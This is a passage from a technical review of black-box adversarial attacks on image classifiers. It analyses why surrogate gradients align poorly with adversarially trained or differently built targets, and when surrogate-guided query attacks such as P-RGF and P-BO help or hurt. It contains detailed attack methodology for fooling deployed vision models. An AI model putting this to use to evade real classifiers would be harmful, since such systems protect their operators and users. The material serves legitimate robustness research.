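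The surrogate's and target's gradients can be large at the same pixels and still have a cosine similarity near zero if their signs are unrelated. A surrogate that is sensitive to the right parts of the image may therefore still be a poor guide, because the attacker also needs to know whether to make each pixel lighter or darker.

The experiment supports a link between edges and robustness, but edges account for only part of the robustness. The paper does not report the cosine similarity between the tested model's gradients and those of other robust models. The inference from shared edges to shared gradients is based on the pictures and the high cosine similarities between robust models.

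### Smaller gradients and a smoother loss

Adversarial training also makes the target harder to attack from any direction. The training procedure minimises the worst loss near each image, which is the sum of two parts:

loss at the image + (worst nearby loss − loss at the image)

For a small budget ε under the ℓ2 norm, the bracket is roughly ε times the length of the input gradient. Where the gradient is zero, the bracket is about ½κε², where κ is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. Minimising the bracket therefore shortens the gradient and flattens the loss.

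Measurements confirm both effects. Wang, Zheng and colleagues plotted the gradient entries of standard and robust classifiers and found that the robust classifiers' entries clustered much more tightly around zero. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that κ fell consistently as the training budget grew.

Demontis and colleagues offer a way to separate these effects from alignment. In their analysis, the success of a transferred attack depends on the length of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss surface would vary if the surrogate were trained on different data.

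Suppose a standard target's gradient has length 10 and an alignment of 0.05 with a surrogate's gradient, while a robust target's gradient has length 1 and an alignment of 0.0125 with the same surrogate's gradient. A small step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the standard target's loss by 10 × 0.05 × ε, or 0.5ε, and the robust target's loss by 0.0125ε, which is 40 times less. The shorter gradient accounts for a factor of 10 and the poorer alignment for a factor of 4. An attacker with each target's exact gradient would lose only the factor of 10.

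The distinction matters because a short gradient handicaps guided and unguided attacks alike. The break-even alignment depends on the number of queries and the size of the image, and the length of the gradient does not enter into it. If adversarial training only shortened gradients, robust targets would be harder to fool, but a surrogate would save the same proportion of queries as before. (If the service rounds its scores, a shorter gradient could even favour the surrogate slightly, since rounding affects random directions most.)

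The smoother loss doesn't explain the poor alignment either. In experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the curvature falls steeply at small training budgets and then levels off, while the cosine similarity keeps declining. If smoothness caused the poor alignment, the cosine similarity should level off too. Smoothness even helps an attacker who has a good gradient estimate, because the direction stays accurate over a longer step.

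### Transfer attacks on robust ImageNet models

Most experiments on robust targets record only whether adversarial images transfer. This is indirect evidence about gradient alignment, because an attack can also fail when the target is hard to fool. *RobustBlack* is the broadest such study, and it includes enough other attacks on the same targets to help distinguish poor alignment from the target's robustness.

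Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Nine are pure transfer attacks. Two, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries to the target, and the other two, Square and SignFlip, use only queries. The surrogates in the main experiments were all standard models. The robust targets came from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained and otherwise defended classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack.

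The study's best-known result is for LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves many versions of it along the way, and attacks them together. It fooled a standard target on 87.39% of images, but a robust model released by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues in 2020 on only 2.17%. The standard target is a ResNet-50 and the robust one a smaller ResNet-18, but the drop is about as large when both are ResNet-50s, from 90.11% to either 1.33% or 2.92%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

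The other attacks fail in the same way. On the ResNet-50 pair, a basic momentum attack (MI-FGSM) falls from 57.77% to 1.53%. BASES falls from 81.08% to 2.83% and TREMBA from 89.56% to 3.56%, although both can use the target's responses to adjust the attack.

Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the computation for BASES and TREMBA against the robust ResNet-50, but their success rates were still only 2.56% and 5.24%. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 helps more, and LGV then succeeds on about 15% of images. At that budget, however, adding the same fixed pattern to every photograph fools the robust model on about 10%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that changes this large can damage an image enough to confuse many classifiers, whether or not their gradients agree, so they also use 4/255 as their main budget.

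They reproduced the result with newer attacks in their own experiments. They made adversarial images on a standard ResNet-50 and submitted them to a robust ResNet-50. Plain PGD succeeded on two of 500 images (0.4%). Six attacks designed to transfer, including ones from 2025 and 2026, succeeded on 0.6% to 2.2%.

### Poor transfer or a hard target

The success rate of a white-box attack indicates how many images any attack can be expected to break within the budget. The next table compares LGV with AutoAttack, which has full access to the target, and Square, which uses no surrogate. Square changes randomly placed squares of the image, keeps the changes that help, and in this study stops after 1,000 queries. The figures are percentages from Djilani and colleagues, except in the last column, which is LGV's success rate divided by AutoAttack's.

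| Robust target | AutoAttack | Square | LGV, standard surrogate | LGV as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 2.3 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 7 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 4 |

Against a standard ResNet-50, a white-box attack at this budget succeeds on nearly every image, so adversarial training cuts white-box success by a factor of about 2.3. Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of Square, which uses no gradients, falls from 79.04% to 16.06%, a factor of 4.9. LGV's falls by a factor of at least 31. Even if all of Square's decline reflects a harder target, a further factor of six or more is specific to LGV, which relies on a surrogate.

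Alignment may not account for all of that factor. Many of the images that AutoAttack breaks on a robust model can only just be broken, and doing so takes a nearly perfect direction. A surrogate with moderate alignment could fail on most of them and still usefully guide a query-based attack, so success rates exaggerate the decline in a surrogate's value.

A RobustBench model that combines a robust network with a standard one allows a cleaner comparison. AutoAttack breaks it on 25.5% of images, nearly the same rate as for Swin-L, so the two targets are about equally hard for an attacker with full access. But attacks from standard surrogates succeed between 1.5 and 4.4 times as often on the combined model as on Swin-L. BASES, for example, reaches 4.77% on the combined model and 1.26% on Swin-L, and the momentum attack reaches 2.03% and 0.56%. Djilani and colleagues attribute the difference to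 the standard network inside the combined model, which resembles the surrogates. This is only one model, and these attacks all still fail on more than 95% of images, but a difference in difficulty can't easily explain the gap.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues routinely correct for difficulty by dividing each transfer rate by the same attack's white-box rate on the same target. For plain PGD from the standard to the robust ResNet-50, this gives 0.4/32.2, or about 1.2%. This correction can make a very weak attack look like a good one. P2FA, a specialised attack, transfers at 0.6% and breaks the robust model only 2.0% of the time even with full access, so its corrected rate is 30%. Dividing by the white-box rate of the strongest attack available, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

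The corrected rates also differ by direction. From the robust ResNet-50 to the standard one, PGD transfers at 5.6%, and the correction leaves this unchanged because the white-box rate on the standard model is 100%. This is more than four times the corrected rate from standard to robust, although the cosine between the two models' gradients at the original image is the same in both directions. Part of the failure must therefore arise later, as the attack moves away from that image. The third factor of Demontis and colleagues is a plausible cause. A standard surrogate has an irregular loss surface, so PGD can settle on a high point that exists only in the surrogate. A query-based attack is less exposed to this because it uses new scores from the target at every step.

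### Defences that only hide the gradient

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and alter the image before classification. JPEG compression discards fine detail, randomisation resizes and pads the image by random amounts, and a denoiser is a network trained to remove adversarial changes. The classifier is often still a standard one that responds to the same non-robust features. The system can nevertheless look robust, because the gradient may be missing or too noisy for a white-box attacker to follow.

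Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF against one defence of each of these three kinds. They smoothed the surrogate's gradient first, and it still helped the attack. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) suggests why smoothing works. A standard model's loss has many small ripples that differ from model to model. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over slightly altered copies of the image removes much of the ripple and keeps the broader slope, which other models are more likely to share. Across 5,000 samples, the averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the target's gradient than the ordinary one.

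Wang, Zheng and colleagues obtained a similar result against newer defences. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 behind several kinds of image cleaning. Their surrogate was the same ResNet-50 behind a different, simplified and partly randomised cleaner. Computing the gradient from five random passes instead of one raised their success rate from 67.4% to 82.2% against JPEG compression, and from 49.0% to 63.6% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. These rates are higher than a real attacker could expect, because the surrogate and the target share a classifier, and because JPEG compression makes that classifier mislabel about 11% of the images even without an attack. Still, the perturbation budget was 4/255, the same as in the experiment where only 0.4% of images transferred from a standard to a robust ResNet-50.

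Smoothing the gradient does much less to overcome adversarial training. TI-FGSM, one of the attacks in *RobustBlack*, blurs the surrogate's gradient before each step. It succeeds on 2.30% of images against the robust ResNet-50, compared with 1.53% for the momentum attack. Against the standard ResNet-50, it succeeds on 43.59%, compared with 57.77% for the momentum attack. Blurring seems to move the gradient slightly towards the broad shapes that robust models respond to and away from the fine patterns that standard models share. If ripples were the main cause of the misalignment, blurring should have helped far more against the robust model.

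If a defence only hides its gradient, attacks that do not use that gradient should do better than attacks that do. This happens with DiffPure, where PGD on the bare classifier succeeds on 6.0% of images, while images made with the substitute cleaner succeed on 63.6%. The order is reversed for the robust ResNet-50. White-box PGD succeeds on 32.2% of images in the tests of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, while in *RobustBlack*, at the same perturbation budget, Square succeeds on about 16% and no attack with standard surrogates exceeds 6%, even with extra computation. The robust model's gradient accurately shows where the model is weak, but a standard surrogate's gradient is different.

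## What a different architecture does to gradient agreement

Standard models' gradients agree only slightly, and the amount varies between pairs of architectures. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five standard ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. For 100 photographs that every model labelled correctly, the average cosine between two models' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the pairs.

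The paper calls such gradients almost orthogonal, but how useful they are to an attacker varies widely between pairs of models, as the table shows for 224 by 224 pixel images.

| Pair of models | Mean cosine | Unguided queries it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets | 0.03 to 0.04 | 140 to 240 |
| VGG-16 and any of the others | 0.02 | 60 |
| GoogLeNet and a ResNet | 0.01 | 15 |

The break-even alignment for 50 queries at this image size is 0.018. A ResNet is therefore a useful guide to another ResNet, VGG-16 is barely worth following, and GoogLeNet falls short. (The cosines have only two decimal places, so 0.01 could mean anything from 4 to 34 queries.)

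### Why attacks still transfer

Liu and colleagues also found that most adversarial images fooled the other models. A single step along VGG-16's gradient made ResNet-152 mislabel 80% of the photographs. Random noise of about the same size made it mislabel only 17%, so the direction of the step mattered.

The steps were very large, changing a typical colour value by about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the loss were linear, a step of that size at a cosine of 0.02 would raise ResNet-152's loss as much as a step of about 0.5 along its own gradient. That is substantial, since a white-box attack fooled ResNet-152 on every photograph with an average change of 1.25. When Liu and colleagues made adversarial images with changes of only 1.2 to 1.6, at most 16% transferred between any two models. A small cosine can therefore be enough for a pure transfer attack when the budget is large but not when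 it is small.

The loss is not linear over such a distance, however. For the photograph that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, moving against VGG-16's gradient led to a wrong label sooner than moving in a random direction did, even though it should make the correct label more likely. They also mapped where each of the five models stopped labelling this photograph correctly, on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and one random direction, and the five boundaries nearly coincided. Models can therefore have broadly similar regions they classify correctly around an image, even when their gradients at the image differ. This evidence comes from only one photograph, but such a pattern would help explain why smoothing a surrogate's gradient improves its agreement with the target's.

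### How much a new random start changes

Two models with the same architecture also differ, because each starts training from different random weights. Any effect of architecture has to be measured against this baseline.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. They made 10,000 adversarial images on one copy, the surrogate, and tested them on the other 100, the targets. On average, the images fooled a target 36% of the time, and in 23% of cases the target gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The results also depended on the surrogate. When they repeated the attack from a second copy with identical settings, matching images from the two surrogates had the same outcome 80% of the time, mostly because neither image fooled any target. Without the images that fooled no target,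 agreement fell to 27%.

The 36% is low partly because the attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary makes it fail. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used attacks that push further, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. These attacks transferred 86% of the time between separately trained copies of the small network ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10.

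*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful baseline because it covers both copies and other architectures in the same experiment. The experiment used PGD on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, at which a white-box attack fools every target on every image. The table gives the percentage of images that transferred. ViT-B/16 and Swin are vision transformers, which process an image in patches.

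| Surrogate | Separate copy of itself | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.5 | – | 36.1 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| VGG-19 | 79.4 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 51.8 | 27.5 | – | 17.7 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.3 | 19.7 | 21.5 | – | 21.2 |

Retraining ResNet-50 from a new random start lowers the success rate from 100% to 61.5%, and replacing the target with ViT-B/16 lowers it to 18.9%. Nearly half of the total drop therefore occurs without any change of architecture. For a ViT-B/16 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target, the share is about three fifths.

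All three convolutional surrogates in the table have almost the same success rate against ViT-B/16. Some of these successes may come from photographs so close to ViT-B/16's decision boundary that almost any disturbance would change the label. If so, the surrogates provide even less guidance than the 18% success rate suggests.

None of these experiments measured the gradient cosine between copies. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fly's visual system, measured it for some small convolutional networks used as a comparison. Between networks of the same size with different random starts, the cosine averaged −0.08, yet attacks transferred 29% or 50% of the time, depending on how the study set the size of the change. This is weak evidence about ImageNet models, because there were only three such pairs and the task was not photograph classification, but it does show that a shared architecture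 does not guarantee aligned gradients.

Katzir and Elovici suggest that the starting weights continue to shape the decision boundary wherever training images are sparse. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found that the starting weights contributed little to the poor quality of standard models' gradients, but it tested whether gradients highlight the informative part of an image. Two gradients could both highlight that part and still have unrelated signs.

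### How the architecture shapes the gradient

Backpropagation computes an input gradient by working backwards through the network, so each layer affects the result. In a convolutional network, several overlapping filter positions cover each colour value, and its gradient entry is the sum of their contributions. Many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values and so passes the gradient back only to that one.

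A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the 768 colour values of each patch by the same matrix, E. The result for each patch is a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix the tokens, with weights that depend on the image, so that even the first such layer can connect opposite corners. A convolutional network needs many layers to do this. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token for patch i, the gradient for the patch itself is

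Eᵀgᵢ

The gradient in every patch is a mixture of the same patterns, the rows of E, and it can change abruptly at patch edges.

The patch embedding limits how closely a model's gradient can agree with another model's, but not by much. ViT-T/16, a small transformer, has tokens of 192 numbers, so its gradient in each patch can vary in only 192 of the 768 possible dimensions. If another model's gradient had no relation to those dimensions, the highest cosine ViT-T/16 could reach would be about √(192/768), or 0.5. ViT-B/16 has tokens of 768 numbers, so it may not have this limit at all. The patch embedding therefore cannot by itself explain cosines of a few hundredths. Pairing a transformer with a convolutional network does not rule out close agreement either, since the robust transformer XCiT-L12 had a cosine of 0.49 with a robust ResNet.

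ResNets and transformers both have skip connections, so these do not distinguish the two families. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a route around the layer. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving this route more weight made attacks from ResNets transfer better, so the gradient's route through a surrogate does affect transfer.

Mahmood and colleagues came closest to testing single differences, by comparing transformers with one another:

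- **Patch size.** On CIFAR-10, attacks from ViT-B/16 succeeded on 99.6% of images against a copy, but on 57.1% against ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. In the other direction the rate was 84.1%.
- **Depth.** Attacks from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, which has twice as many layers, still succeeded on 88.9%.
- **Input resolution.** On ImageNet, attacks from ViT-L/16 at 224 by 224 pixels succeeded on 64.5% against the version that takes 512 by 512, and on 43.4% in reverse.

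The rate between copies may be inflated, because large transformers usually start from weights pretrained on a larger image dataset, and copies may share those weights. The effect of resolution is harder to interpret, because resizing an image between the two models can destroy fine patterns. Still, attacks from ViT-B/16 succeeded less often against the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 (39.6%) than against ResNet-50 (44.0%).

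No comparison here isolates the effect of replacing local filters with attention. Ma and colleagues' convolutional networks were trained for 90 passes through the data with simple cropping and flipping, while their transformers were trained for 300 passes with a different optimiser and blended images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that blending alone lowers gradient agreement, so training may explain part of the apparent effect of architecture.

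### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Mahmood and colleagues tested transfer in both directions, using the most successful of three attacks for each pair of models. Their perturbation budget was about 16/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. BiT-50x1 is a convolutional network pretrained on a larger image collection.

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | A to B (%) | B to A (%) |
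|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-152 | 40.8 | 22.1 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | BiT-50x1 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-56 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-56 | 9.0 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet | BiT-50x1 | ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Attacks between transformers and ResNets can transfer better in one direction than the other, but the better direction varies. On ImageNet, attacks from transformers to ResNets succeeded almost twice as often as the reverse, while on CIFAR-100 they succeeded less than half as often. At the smaller budget used by Ma and colleagues, both directions were similarly poor, with success rates of 19.7% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 18.9% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16.

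*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found that attacks transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way around. It links this to transformers' weaker reliance on fine, high-frequency patterns. It also reports that the advantage of transformer surrogates sometimes appears only at large budgets. This dependence on budget could reconcile the two ImageNet results, but it would not explain the reversal on CIFAR-100.

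The cosine between two models' gradients at the original image is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so if attacks transfer better in one direction, the cause must be something else, such as one model being easier to fool. In an extreme case, Katzir and Elovici attacked small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. The resulting images fooled other copies of the surrogate only 8% of the time, but fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees rather than neural networks, 74% of the time. The random forests were probably just easier to fool. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found a smaller difference between target models among convolutional networks for medical images. Attacks succeeded on 81% to 82% of images against Inception-v3 and on 72% to 74% against ResNet-50, with little variation between surrogates.

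The last row of Mahmood and colleagues' results also shows that architecture family is an unreliable predictor of transfer. ViT-B/16 is a much better surrogate for ResNet-50 than BiT-50x1 is, even though BiT-50x1 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports similar exceptions for targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, a standard method succeeded on 70.0% of images against the convolutional DenseNet-121 and on 13.4% against Swin. But it did even worse against Inception-v3 (9.1%), which is also convolutional. The method succeeded on 10.6% of images from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 and on 61.9% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

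Better attacks can transfer between architecture families. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports average success rates of 89.9% to 98.4% for attacks transferred from three convolutional surrogates to a mix of convolutional networks and transformers, with the largest improvements on transformers. The attack searches in the compressed code of an image-generating model instead of adjusting colour values directly, so it may find broad changes that affect many models. This suggests that the two families share weaknesses that attacks using a surrogate's raw pixel gradient miss.

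An attacker who uses the surrogate to guide queries still needs that gradient, and a mismatch makes it much less useful. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* measured the average size of the change needed to fool a target after 10,000 label-only queries. Its Prior-OPT attack, guided by ResNet-50, needed a change of 2.16 against ResNet-101, compared with 4.75 for an attack with no surrogate. Against Swin, the same surrogate reduced the change only from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding a second surrogate, the transformer ConViT, reduced it to 4.90. Similarly, an attack that fits its prior weight to the target uses a lower weight for ViT-B/16.

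### Testing the cause by aligning two models

A poor match between two models could come from their architectures or from idiosyncratic features that each happened to learn. Ma and colleagues' method, model alignment, helps distinguish these explanations. It fine-tunes a trained surrogate for one pass through the training data so that its output probabilities match those of a second model, the witness. Because the surrogate's architecture does not change, fine-tuning should not help if architecture alone caused the mismatch. If idiosyncratic features caused it, the surrogate should become a better guide to many models, including ones it was never fine-tuned to match.

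The table shows the percentage of PGD images that transferred before and after alignment, again with a budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate | Witness | To ResNet-50 | To DenseNet-121 | To ViT-B/16 | To Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 61.5 | 50.6 | 18.9 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-50 | another ResNet-50 | 71.4 | 59.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 20.5 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
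| ViT-B/16 | none | 19.7 | 22.0 | 51.3 | 21.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 32.6 | 38.6 | 80.4 | 42.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-T/16 | 29.4 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 41.2 |

Between convolutional networks, much of the gap seems to come from features particular to individual models. After alignment with ResNet-18 as the witness model, ResNet-50 transfers better to DenseNet-121 than it did to a copy of itself before alignment. Ma and colleagues suggest that small witnesses work best because they lack the capacity to learn many features that people cannot see, so aligning with them moves the surrogate towards features that most models share.

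The gap between families is harder to close, at least in one direction. Aligning ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 raises its attack success rate against ResNet-50 from 19.7% to 32.6%, but aligning ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 makes it a worse surrogate for every target in the table, including ViT-B/16. Ma and colleagues point to earlier evidence that more layers must change for a ResNet to match a transformer's internal features than for a transformer to match a ResNet's. One pass of fine-tuning may also be too little, so a ResNet might still become a good surrogate for a transformer with more training.

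Alignment also raised the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the witness's, from 0.043 to 0.096 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and from 0.026 to 0.063 for ViT-B/16 and ViT-T/16. At this image size, the surrogate becomes as useful as about 1,400 unguided queries per estimate for the ResNet pair, up from 280, and about 600 for the ViT pair, up from 100. An attacker would gain this much only if the target resembled the witness as closely as the aligned surrogate does.

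Shared features may not fully explain the improvement. Alignment also reduced the magnitude of ResNet-50's gradient by over 40% and the curvature of its loss by about 70%, and a smoother surrogate tends to transfer better whatever features it uses. Ma and colleagues did not report cosines between a convolutional network and a transformer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) presents a later method that raised the cosine between the internal features of ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-B from 0.037 to only 0.055. This measurement is related to the cosine between the two models' gradients but is not the same.

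## Attacks that do worse with a surrogate than without one

The clearest evidence that a surrogate can make an attack worse comes from experiments that run the same attack on the same target with and without the surrogate. In the worst case, the surrogate cut the success rate from 77.5% to 43.9%. The largest losses occurred when the attack gave the surrogate a large fixed weight. In one case the attack adjusted the weight and still did worse, but the loss was smaller and less certain.

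### A fixed weight on the surrogate's gradient

Cheng and colleagues attacked three standard ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, with a standard ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the mean number of queries over successful attacks in brackets. "Coarse" means the attack drew its random directions on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. In the last column, the attack averaged an unguided estimate with the surrogate's gradient, v, at equal weights.

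| Norm and search | Target | No surrogate | P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | Equal averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, full | Inception-v3 | 94.4 (1,565) | 85.4 (1,578) | 92.7 (1,409) | 94.9 (1,263) |
| ℓ∞, full | VGG-16 | 98.8 (1,064) | 92.2 (1,180) | 97.5 (1,131) | 98.9 (851) |
| ℓ∞, full | ResNet-50 | 99.4 (990) | 95.1 (1,046) | 98.3 (891) | 99.2 (758) |
| ℓ2, coarse | Inception-v3 | 99.1 (910) | 98.2 (1,047) | 99.1 (754) | 99.3 (734) |
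| ℓ2, coarse | VGG-16 | 100.0 (372) | 99.7 (634) | 99.9 (359) | 100.0 (332) |
| ℓ2, coarse | ResNet-50 | 99.7 (429) | 99.5 (552) | 99.8 (379) | 99.7 (340) |

On Inception-v3 under the ℓ∞ norm, P-RGF with λ = 0.5 failed on about 90 more images than the unguided attack. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points. The mean query counts, which exclude failures, are almost equal. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means are about 2,040 without the surrogate and 2,810 with it.

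Leaving failed attacks out of the mean query count can even reverse the result. In the full search under the ℓ2 norm, which the table omits, the surrogate lowered the mean for successful attacks on VGG-16 from 749 queries to 710, but raised the mean for all attacks from about 770 to 910, because the success rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. λ = 0.5 lowered the success rate in all twelve combinations of the three targets, two norms and two kinds of search.

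Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image in the coarse search on VGG-16, so their query counts can be compared more fairly. The surrogate raised the mean from 372 queries to 634. The coarse grid had halved the unguided attack's mean, from 749 to 372, but reduced the guided attack's only from 710 to 634. At λ = 0.5, the estimate consists mostly of v, so better random directions barely improve it.

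These losses are larger than expected from the alignment between standard models. Liu and colleagues measured cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets, and at that level P-RGF with λ = 0.5 should beat 50 unguided queries. But they took their measurements on unaltered photographs. Cheng and colleagues tracked the cosine during attacks on Inception-v3 and found that the surrogate's gradient was useful at first but less so later. The surrogate therefore probably speeds up attacks on images that need only a few steps and hinders attacks on images that need many. This would explain how the mean over successes can fall while the number of failures rises.

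The surrogate was still useful. With the same ResNet-152, equal averaging needed fewer queries than the unguided attack in all twelve combinations, and its success rate was never more than 0.2 points lower. This fits the earlier calculation, in which equal averaging wasted far fewer queries on a chance-level surrogate than P-RGF with λ = 0.5 did.

A small fixed weight is safer but can still make the attack worse. With λ = 0.05, the attack on VGG-16 under the ℓ∞ norm succeeded slightly less often than the unguided attack and needed more queries when it did succeed.

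### Using the surrogate's whole loss function

A gradient describes the surrogate's loss only near one image, but the attacker can compute that loss at any image without querying the target. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) uses this extra information in an attack called P-BO.

P-BO builds on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. The attacker keeps a statistical model of the target's loss, called a Gaussian process. For every image within the perturbation budget, the model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty. Each step of the attack works as follows:

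1. Give every candidate image a score equal to its predicted loss plus β times its uncertainty.
2. Search for the candidate with the highest score, which requires no queries.
3. Query the target at that image.
4. Update the model with the result.

The uncertainty term leads the attack to try images unlike those it has already queried. A function called the kernel measures how similar two images are, and so how much querying one reveals about the other.

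Before any queries, an ordinary Gaussian process predicts the same loss everywhere, usually zero. P-BO predicts the surrogate's loss, f′, instead. After T queries, its prediction at image x is

f′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y′)

Here y and y′ are the target's and the surrogate's losses at the queried images. The vector k(x) holds the similarities between x and the queried images, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the queried images. P-BO therefore uses its queries to estimate the difference between the two models' losses, then adds that difference to the surrogate's loss.

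Suppose the attacker has queried one image, where the target's loss was 1.5 and the surrogate's was 2. A candidate image has a similarity of 0.8 to the queried one, and the surrogate's loss at the candidate is 3. P-BO predicts that the target's loss there will be 3 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 2) = 2.6. Without the surrogate, the prediction would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the candidate had no similarity to the queried image, P-BO would predict the surrogate's loss, 3.

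The uncertainty is 0.6 at the first candidate and 1 at the second, with or without the surrogate, because the formula for uncertainty depends only on which images the attacker has queried. A poor surrogate therefore makes the predictions worse without increasing the uncertainty.

### When the surrogate loosens the guarantee

Cheng, Miao and colleagues analyse this risk with a regret bound. The regret of a query is the gap between the highest loss within the budget and the loss at the queried image. If R is the total regret over T queries, the best image found falls short of the maximum by at most R/T. They prove that

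R ≤ ‖f − f′‖ · √(8Tγ / log(1 + 1/σ²))

Here γ limits how much can be learned about any function from T queries, and σ² is a noise level that the proof assumes. Neither depends on the surrogate. The norm ‖·‖, which is defined by the kernel, measures how large and irregular a function is. Without a surrogate, f′ is zero and the first factor is ‖f‖. The surrogate therefore tightens the bound only if subtracting its loss f′ from f leaves a function with a smaller norm, so that ‖f − f′‖ < ‖f‖.

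The paper illustrates how demanding this condition is with two linear functions, f(x) = w·x and f′(x) = w′·x. Their gradients are w and w′. If both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of α, and the kernel depends only on the distance between images, the condition becomes

‖w − w′‖² = 2 − 2α ≤ 1

The surrogate therefore tightens the bound only if the alignment α is greater than 1/2, an angle of less than 60 degrees. This threshold is far above the break-even alignment of 0.014 for 50 queries on Inception-v3. At an alignment of 0.04, the bound is 39% looser than with no surrogate.

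The threshold is high because P-BO adds the surrogate's full loss to its predictions before checking any of it against the target. When the two gradients are perpendicular, subtracting w′ removes nothing from w and adds an error of length 1. Using λf′ in place of f′, with λ between 0 and 1, adds a smaller error. The squared length becomes 1 − 2λα + λ², which is below 1 whenever λ is positive and less than 2α. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.04 therefore tightens the bound at any positive weight below 0.08.

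The bound only limits how badly the attack can do, so a looser bound doesn't prove that the attack will do worse. The linear example uses one gradient to describe the whole loss, but real losses can be similar over a wide region even when their gradients at a given image are nearly perpendicular. The proof also assumes that β equals ‖f − f′‖, which would make the attack explore more when the surrogate is poor, but an attacker doesn't know this quantity, and the experiments fix β at 3.

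### P-BO on ImageNet

The loss appeared in the experiments as well as in the bound. Cheng, Miao and colleagues again used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, with 1,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The fitted version re-estimates its weight from the target's responses at every step. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

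| Search | Target | No surrogate | Weight 1 | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Inception-v3 | 89.2 (105) | 60.8 (75) | 91.4 (58) |
| Full | MobileNet-v2 | 97.8 (85) | 78.7 (26) | 98.7 (54) |
| Full | ViT-B/16 | 77.5 (140) | 43.9 (115) | 83.6 (93) |
| Coarse | Inception-v3 | 94.1 (58) | 85.4 (90) | 94.4 (45) |
| Coarse | MobileNet-v2 | 98.2 (61) | 86.8 (56) | 98.8 (60) |
| Coarse | ViT-B/16 | 86.7 (116) | 67.5 (240) | 88.2 (81) |

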